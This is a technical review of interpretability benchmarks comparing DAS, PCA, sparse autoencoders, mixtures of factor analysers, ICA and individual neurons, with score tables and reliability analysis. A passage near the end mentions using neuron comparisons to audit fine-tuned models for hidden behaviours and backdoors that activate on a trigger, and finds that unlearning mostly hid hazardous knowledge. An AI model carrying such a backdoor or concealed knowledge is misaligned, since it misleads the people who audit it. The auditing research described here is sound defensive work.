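Most of the studies so far tested methods on different tasks, so their scores can't be compared directly. Several benchmarks now compare the methods on the same tasks. The results depend on what counts as success and on where each method uses labels. PCA and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find directions without labels, but someone still has to choose which direction represents a given feature, and most benchmarks use labels for that.

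### Locating a known variable

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), tests how well each method finds an intermediate variable in a hypothesised computation. For example, a model adding 17 + 25 might represent whether it has to carry a one. Patching in the value of that variable from 30 + 47, where nothing carries, should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is interchange accuracy, the usual measure for DAS.

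Another task uses multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object. The hypothesis is that the model works out the position of the right choice and then looks up its letter. If the right choice is second in the other prompt, patching the position should make the model answer with whichever letter is second in the original prompt.

DAS uses the predicted answers to learn its directions. For PCA, SAE latents and neurons, the researchers used the same answers only to learn a mask that selects which coordinates to patch. A fifth method patches the whole activation.

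These are the scores for Llama-3.1-8B, as percentages averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The science questions are also multiple choice.

| Method | Position, colour questions | Position, science questions | Carrying a one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 74 (84) | 54 (65) |
| Neurons | 66 (73) | 69 (82) | 47 (58) |
| PCA | 53 (74) | 72 (83) | 37 (56) |
| SAE latents | 58 (65) | 55 (67) | 38 (55) |
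| Whole activation | 46 (68) | 47 (72) | 35 (45) |

DAS had the best average on every test in the benchmark except the one for carrying in Gemma-2-2B, where all the methods were at chance. DAS does well partly because it is trained to maximise the same measure that the benchmark reports. The experiments with planted pathways showed that high interchange accuracy doesn't guarantee that a direction is part of the model's own mechanism.

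PCA did very poorly on the colour questions. It did worst in Qwen-2.5-0.5B, averaging 22% at locating the answer itself, compared with 35% for patching the whole activation. Mueller and colleagues suspect that about 100 training examples were too few. A hundred activations can vary along at most 99 directions, while Llama's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. The science questions support this explanation, because they had more than 2,000 training examples and PCA did slightly better than neurons at finding the same kind of variable. PCA also did much better in some layers than its average suggests. In Gemma's best layer, it located the answer to the colour questions 96% of the time.

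For these tasks, the "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream, so this row is almost a control that uses arbitrary axes. PCA and SAEs generally did no better, which is quite a bad sign for them. A random rotation of the stream would be a useful further control.

The benchmark also includes the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small. The goal was to separate the position of the repeated name from its identity in the outputs of four S-Inhibition heads. The score was the squared error in predicting the patched model's logit difference, so lower is better. For position, DAS scored 2.20, neurons 2.22, PCA 2.24 and whole heads 2.45. The choice of method mattered little once the researchers knew which heads to examine.

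### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) tests whether a method can change one fact about a city without changing others. If researchers patch the language of Paris with Tokyo's, the model should output Japanese as the language of Paris but still output Europe as its continent.

In Mueller and colleagues' version, half of the prompts ask about the patched attribute and half ask about a different one. A patch that changes everything and a patch that changes nothing therefore each get about half the answers right.

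| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| Neurons | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
| PCA | 62 (74) | 48 (54) | 53 (57) |
| SAE latents | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) |
| Whole activation | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |

These scores are also for Llama. Even DAS was only modestly better than a useless patch at isolating the country. SAE latents had mixed results: they averaged higher than PCA in all six RAVEL comparisons across Llama and Gemma, but lower in all four comparisons on science questions. Mueller and colleagues, who report these scores, nevertheless describe SAE latents as the weakest option apart from whole activations.

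### Comparing methods for finding circuits

The benchmark also tests methods that rank the connections between components. It builds circuits of ten sizes from each ranking and measures the gap between each circuit's logit difference and the whole model's, as a share of the effect to be recovered. The score is the average gap across the ten sizes, so zero is perfect. Random rankings score about 0.7.

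On IOI in GPT-2 small, exact activation patching scored 0.02 and attribution patching scored 0.03. In Qwen-2.5-0.5B, exact patching scored 0.49, worse than attribution patching, which scored 0.15, or 0.02 when it used gradients from five steps between the two prompts. This is odd, because attribution patching is an estimate of exact patching. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it was slow, and they note that measuring connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together.

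The choice of replacement activation mattered more in GPT-2. Attribution patching's score worsened from 0.03 to 0.29 when the researchers used average activations instead of activations from a second prompt. The evaluation also used second prompts, which probably favoured rankings made with them.

### What non-linear methods gained

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that invited other researchers to improve these scores. Only one team entered the part about locating variables. It submitted two extensions of DAS. One adds a small MLP during training, and the other is simpler and adds only a nonlinear function (tanh).

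Both methods did much better than DAS on RAVEL in Llama. The average for countries rose from 58% to 70%, for languages from 63% to 72%, and for continents from 75% to 83% or 84%. On the colour questions, the MLP version raised the score for position from 77% to 81%. The simpler version did no better than DAS on carrying a one, scoring 53% to DAS's 54%.

The gains need careful interpretation because a flexible map can compute a variable that the model doesn't represent. The simpler version did as well as the MLP version on RAVEL, so the MLP's extra flexibility probably didn't cause the gains, but both versions are more flexible than ordinary DAS. Arad and colleagues call for more controls. An obvious control would be to train the same maps on a copy of Llama with random weights.

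### Detecting and steering concepts

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested whether a direction can be used to detect a concept in text and to make a model write about it. They did not test what role the concept plays in a computation. For each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, they took 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE latents. For each concept, they prepared 72 training texts that contained it and 72 that didn't.

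The detection score is AUROC on new texts, including some that use a related word in a different sense. For steering, the researchers add the direction to the model's activations while it follows an unrelated instruction. A language model then gives the response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

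A response with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, but a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

| Method | What it was given | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | Labelled texts | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | Labelled texts | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | Labelled texts | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | The concept's description | 0.929 | 0.894 |
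| SAE latent chosen with labels | Labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | Labelled texts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE latent with the matching published label | The concept's description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | Texts containing the concept | 0.652 | 0.105 |

Counting words worked almost as well as the best methods, which means much of the detection task depends on vocabulary. Using labels to choose an SAE latent greatly improved detection but not steering, which fits the earlier finding that a latent can respond to a concept without promoting it in the output. The linear classifier was also better at detection than at steering.

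Wu and colleagues fitted PCA only to texts that contained the concept, so centring could have removed the concept itself. But they found no significant difference when they included texts without it. PCA more likely did poorly because most concepts account for too little of the variation to determine the first component.

The SAEs did poorly partly because of their labels. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched SAE latents in Gemma-2-9B to the tags that users had given posts on Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball". They kept the 50 best matches among latents with a high enough output score. On several forums, these latents steered about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, did in AxBench, where it scored about 0.6. They still did worse than prompting. Random latents with their published labels did about as badly as the SAEs had in AxBench.

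The new result shows that some latents steer well, but it doesn't show that an SAE will have a good latent for a concept someone needs. Jørgensen and Hansen chose concepts that the latents already matched, whereas someone trying to steer a model usually starts with the concept. Their simpler labels also improved the scores for prompting.

### Dividing activations into regions

PCA and SAEs use the same set of directions everywhere in activation space. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, instead use a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), which divides the space into regions and gives each region its own directions. An activation in region k is approximately

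h ≈ μₖ + Wₖz

where μₖ is the region's centre, the columns of Wₖ are its local directions, and z gives the position along them. Training adjusts the centres and directions to make the observed activations as probable as possible, without using labels. An activation near a boundary can belong partly to several regions.

This could suit curved features such as the circle for days of the week, where each region could cover a short arc, with one local direction running along it. Shafran and colleagues trained MFAs with 1,000 to 32,000 regions and ten local directions in each. One region in Llama contained uses of the word "National". Moving an activation towards the region's centre promoted words such as "Museum" and "Association", while the region's local directions separated sports leagues from political committees.

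They tested MFA on Mueller and colleagues' tasks, again using labels to learn a mask. The table shows accuracy in the best layer.

| Model and variable | PCA | SAE latents | MFA | Neurons | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
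| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

MFA beat PCA and SAEs on every RAVEL variable, including language, and came close to DAS on several. It did less well on multiple-choice questions, losing to PCA in Llama. When the researchers restricted the mask to the regions' centres in Gemma, the RAVEL scores hardly changed, but the position score fell from 80% to 39%. Gemma therefore seems to encode a city's continent by which region the activation is in, and an answer's position by variation within regions.

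Shafran and colleagues also report that 96% of an MFA decomposition was interpretable, compared with 29% for SAEs. But they used published labels to judge SAE latents, whereas they judged MFA's local positions by comparing texts near each other with texts far apart. The difference may therefore partly reflect how they judged each method.

### Looking for non-Gaussian directions

*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) returns to independent component analysis (ICA), an older method that Cunningham and colleagues had used as a baseline for SAEs. ICA searches for directions whose readings look as unlike a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) as possible. It does this because a direction that mixes many independent features tends to have readings that follow a bell curve, whereas one that isolates a single rare feature has readings near zero on most tokens and large ones on a few.

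Liu and Han first rescale each activation to length 1, which limits the influence of massive activations. They then centre the activations and whiten them, which makes the variance equal in every direction. Finally, they rotate the axes to make the values along them as non-Gaussian as possible.

The earlier example of legal and French texts shows why this can succeed where PCA fails. The two features lay 60 degrees apart, at (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), and the variances along the two principal components were in the ratio 1.5 to 0.5. Whitening divides the coordinates by √1.5 and √0.5, which makes the features perpendicular by moving them to (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71).

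After whitening, the variance is the same in every direction, but the shape of the distribution still differs. Excess kurtosis, which is high when extreme values are common and zero for a bell curve, is about 15.1 along either feature and 7.5 midway between them. Liu and Han use a different measure of non-Gaussianity, but it also favours directions that isolate a rare feature. But like PCA, standard ICA can't return more directions than the space has dimensions.

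They argue that earlier studies underestimated ICA because standard software often fails on language-model activations. With a million activations per layer, ICA passed a strict convergence test on only two of GPT-2 small's 12 layers. Rescaling the activations and allowing a few unstable components raised this to ten.

Liu and Han compared ICA with other methods using tests from the SAEBench suite. In one test, they trained classifiers that could use only a few components. ICA did better than PCA in GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, and about as well as public SAEs. In another, they removed the components most associated with one class of text and measured how selectively this damaged a classifier for that class. ICA did better than SAEs when relatively few components were removed, but SAEs did as well or better when many were removed. Liu and Han didn't include PCA in the removal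 test.

### The results side by side

"Labels" in the table includes any labels used to select components after fitting. The percentages are averages over layers, except those for MFA and the PCA scores compared with it, which come from the best layer.

| Method | Labels | Main assumption | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | To learn directions | The variable fits in a linear subspace | Position in Llama's colour questions: 77%, against 66% for neurons | Carrying in Gemma: 31%, at chance |
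| Neurons | To select | The variable uses a subset of coordinates | Second to DAS on most tests | Carrying in Gemma: 33%, at chance |
| PCA | To select | The feature accounts for much of the variance | Position in Llama's science questions: 72%, against 69% for neurons | Answer in Qwen's colour questions: 22%, against 35% for the whole activation |
| SAE latents | To select, or none | Features are linear and rarely active | Steering close to LoRA with well-matched latents | Position in Llama's science questions: 55%, against 69% for neurons |
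| Mean difference | To find the direction | The feature shifts the average activation | Detection: 0.942, the top score | Steering: 0.239, against 0.894 for prompting |
| MFA | To select | Activations form regions with a few local directions | Continent in Gemma: 86%, against 70% for PCA | Position in Llama: 71%, against 74% for PCA |
| ICA | To select | Useful directions have non-Gaussian readings | Classifiers: better than PCA in three models | Removing many components: no better than SAEs |

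### How large does a difference have to be?

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the general quality tests in SAEBench. As part of the audit, Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the test's random seed. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two single runs must differ by about 3.93s before the difference is reliable at the 95% level.

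| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier using five latents, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Readability of latents | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Classifier using one latent, standard datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, changing the target attribute | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| Selective damage after removing 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

On the removal test, where ICA beat SAEs, an SAE would have to score nearly twice the average for the difference to be reliable. Chanin found that scores on this test often fell as SAEs trained for longer. On another test, which measures whether removing latents can correct a biased classifier, a perfect artificial SAE scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends using neither test. Liu and Han acknowledge the problem with the removal test, so their results with classifiers are better evidence for ICA.

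Scores from classifiers that use a few latents tracked the true quality of SAEs trained on artificial data with known features. But when the classifiers used 16 latents, nearly all the SAEs scored above 99% at detecting single features, even though the average cosine similarity between their directions and the true ones was only 0.56 to 0.79. Different tests also ranked similar SAEs differently, with an average correlation between rankings of only 0.08 when Chanin compared four variants of one design.

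Chanin didn't audit Mueller and colleagues' benchmark or AxBench, but small test sets are a reason for caution there too. The public test set for the colour task has only 50 questions. If these are independent, the standard error at 70% accuracy is about 6.5 percentage points, so MFA's 3.8-point loss to PCA in Llama could easily be chance. Shafran and colleagues also scored MFA on the validation questions and copied the other methods' scores from the original benchmark. RAVEL has 1,000 test prompts, which reduces the standard error to about 1.5 points. The gaps of one to three points between SAE latents and PCA are still too small to show which is better, but MFA's lead of nearly 16 points over PCA on continents in Gemma is much too large to be sampling error.

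## Can individual neurons be read directly?

Patching a neuron means replacing one number with its value from another run, which requires no labels, training or search for a direction. It also avoids the kind of spurious direction that DAS found in GPT-2's MLP layer, which depended on combining neurons.

Reading individual neurons is useful for finding interpretable features only if a person can describe what the neurons do. Most researchers came to think this was usually impossible, but several studies in 2026 reopened the question.

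### What one neuron does

A neuron in GPT-2 takes one reading of the residual stream and applies a nonlinear function to it. Many newer models use gated neurons, which take two readings. If x is the input to the MLP layer, and g, u and w are fixed vectors learned in training, then

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

change to the stream = a w

SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings strongly negative ones close to zero. If the readings are 4 and −2, the activation a is about −7.9. If they are −4 and −2, it is about 0.14, because the gate is nearly closed.

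A neuron can only add or subtract one vector, w, at varying strengths. Adding w and subtracting it can serve different purposes, so recent studies describe a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as its two "poles".

### Why researchers gave up on neurons

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) give three reasons why individual neurons may be hard to read directly. Many neurons respond to unrelated inputs, representations seem to change from layer to layer, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons. The superposition hypothesis offered an explanation for the first problem, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offered a way to work around it.

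Early measurements suggested that few individual neurons could be read directly. Cammarata recalls in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In a 2023 project at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an image model from 2012, principal components gave more complete and easily understood explanations than neurons did.

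### Circuits made of neurons

Some comparisons in earlier circuit studies underrated neurons because they treated the coordinates of the MLP layer's output vector as the neurons. Like the coordinates of the residual stream, these have no nonlinear function of their own, so there is little reason to expect each one to be interpretable.

Arora and colleagues compared actual neurons with output coordinates and SAE latents on subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. For example, "The parents" should be followed by "are", and "The parent" by "is". They used 300 pairs of prompts for each of four templates to rank the neurons, and 40 other pairs for testing. They kept the highest-ranked neurons, set the rest to their average activity, and measured

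faithfulness = (LD circuit − LD none) / (LD all − LD none)

where LD is the logit difference and "none" means that every neuron is at its average. They also did the reverse, ablating the circuit and leaving everything else intact. A perfect circuit scores 1 on the first test and 0 on the second, which would expose backup neurons outside the circuit.

Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. They were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits when the researchers ranked components by averaging gradients over ten steps between the two prompts. The difference disappeared with RelP, which takes the gradient in a simplified copy of the model where quantities such as the attention weights stay fixed at their values for the current prompt. With RelP, about 200 neurons, counted separately at each token position, were enough for near-perfect scores on both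 tests. The model has 458,752 neurons.

These neurons are only part of the mechanism, because the attention heads kept running normally. The connections between neurons were also much less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness, which is too many for anyone to read in a diagram.

In their other main example, the researchers asked the instruction-tuned version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method found 257 important neurons. The researchers picked 23 of these with meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the strength of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states.

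Changing the strength of just one neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the top answer from the capital to the state for most of 50 such questions. This is good evidence that the neuron helps turn a state into its capital. The six-part diagram is weaker evidence about the whole computation, because it leaves out 234 of the 257 neurons and the researchers chose the other 23 partly because they were readable.

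### How many jobs does a neuron have?

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, makes a much broader claim as a working hypothesis. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

The estimate depends on what counts as one function. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata considers this a normal expansion to related concepts, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might say it mixes several functions. Including weak activations also adds related topics. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

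People can find a link between almost any two texts, so the scores of random directions on the same audit would be a useful baseline. In the BERT study, annotators found patterns in random directions as often as in "neurons", although those neurons were output coordinates too.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to define a neuron's "job" more precisely in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a more technical Goodfire study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drove its strong activations and which later components used its output, then grouped the activations by these connections into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, meaning they respond to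 unrelated things.

*NeuronScope* (2026) groups a neuron's activations by the meaning of the text instead and describes polysemanticity as widespread. The two studies' findings about the neurons may not conflict much, since two unrelated texts can activate a neuron for the same computational reason.

### How many neurons does a prediction need?

Tigges and colleagues also tested whether weak activations matter. Their model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons (experts). When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. If the original loss were 2, that would raise perplexity by about 6%. Zeroing an activation that is already close to zero barely changes it, so the usual objection to zero ablation is weaker here.

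inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models and points out that 92.2% leaves out one group of neurons. The model also has a shared expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Counting that expert, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduces this to 12% for the same rise in loss.

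In ordinary dense models, which have no router, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. The share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% across the Gemma 3 family. But the number of neurons needed for each token rose in every family:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
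| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers are compatible with Arora and colleagues' circuit of 200 neurons. That circuit only has to preserve the difference between two verb forms, while the neurons counted in the table have to preserve almost everything the model predicts. A single contrast can therefore be explained with few neurons even if fully explaining one token would take hundreds of thousands.

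Routers can also make neurons look more selective than they are. An expert's neurons process only the tokens that the router sends them, and those tokens may already be similar. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore seems to come from the sorting. This may not apply to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

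### Do the descriptions work on unfamiliar text?

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on each neuron and write a description of it, then tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection.** A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Using these predictions in place of the ablated neuron repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
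- **Writing new text.** From the description, a model wrote text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is fairly easy. Random text rarely mentions Colorado, so even a vague description such as "American places" would do well for a Colorado neuron. Passages about Utah would be a harder test. The writing test is more impressive, because a description that only summarised the known examples would be unlikely to beat all of them. But it can't reveal other kinds of text that activate the neuron.

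testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that the choice of text matters more than these scores. Researchers want interpretability partly to anticipate strange or harmful behaviour, and a description that works on familiar text may fail there. The post asks for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, tokens known to cause odd behaviour, and patterns that the model has to learn within the prompt. It also proposes a simple standard, which is whether the explanation tells us more about the model's behaviour than reading the prompt would.

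The same problem affects much simpler readings. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) separates a reading into the inputs shown to the model and the rule that turns the resulting activations into a statement about each neuron. If every input contains a "for" loop in computer code, a neuron that responds to the word "for" anywhere would look like a loop neuron. To tell the two apart, the researcher also needs inputs where "for" has another role, such as in a comment. According to the paper, studies using templates rarely include such inputs.

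Neurons might still do well on all of this text. The objection is that high scores on ordinary passages can't show it.

### Reading a neuron by what it writes

Shone and Dunlap, whose study Anthropic published, put more weight on what a neuron adds to the output than on what activates it. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to seemingly unrelated prompts about a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. The answers are "John the Ripper" and "John", and the neuron adds "John" in both cases. An automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name.

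To read the vector that a neuron adds, they use the J-lens, a method that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words. If J is a matrix that describes how a small change at the neuron's layer affects the last layer, averaged over many prompts and positions, and U is the unembedding, then

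token scores = U J w

If a neuron adds "John", that token should have a high score. When a neuron's negative activations matter, as with the "John" neuron, we read −w instead of w.

By this measure, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Neurons' outputs also kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers, which answers the worry that representations keep changing from layer to layer.

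The 1% figure doesn't contradict the older finding that neurons respond to unrelated inputs. The "John" neuron does, and predicting when it will fire still requires a description that covers both kinds of input. A neuron could also add one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative, without ever adding both at once.

The J-lens has its own limits. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) points out that a concept's name may take several tokens, and that the concept's representation may contain more than its name. A vector's effect can also change with its strength. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. A single list of tokens would not describe this vector, but Hewitt deliberately trained it to behave this way, so it doesn't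 tell us how often neurons do.

Facts were distributed, as earlier researchers had thought, so Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still read them. Reading them doesn't show how the model combines them, or which would compensate if others were missing, so researchers still have to patch them, including several at a time.

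### Detecting harmful text and steering

In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether readable neurons are useful. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using their descriptions, the passages that activated them most and their J-lens readings, without any training on labelled examples.

The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAE latents also did worse than trained classifiers in Google DeepMind's test. For steering, the chosen neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods.

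Neurons have a practical advantage for finding out what fine-tuning changed, because the fine-tuned model has the same neurons as the original. Researchers can compare them one by one without training a new dictionary. Shone and Dunlap used this comparison to help an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a trigger appears. They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

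### What is left of superposition?

Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the original evidence. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image model whose last layer seemed to have almost no interpretable neurons. When Cammarata changed the architecture but kept the model's size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that mixed unrelated things.

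These results seriously challenge the claim that networks mix unrelated features in their neurons whenever they run out of space. But the results come from one family of image models, and they don't directly explain Bricken and colleagues' neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three ways such a neuron could arise without superposition. For example, a network could store features in perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons.

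Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, because the stream needs compression much more and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Linsefors also cites a method for decomposing a model's weights, which found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there were neurons. These arguments support the expectation but don't test it directly.

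The sizes of the two spaces support the distinction. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons but only 4,096 residual stream dimensions, or one for every 112 neurons. Even if every neuron had a single function, at most 4,096 of their output vectors could be perpendicular to one another. The others would have to overlap, either because they are combinations of a smaller set of features or because the stream holds more features than dimensions.

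Readable neurons would therefore not make principal components of the stream any more readable. But the vectors that neurons write to the stream are candidate directions, and they come from the model's weights rather than the variance of a dataset.
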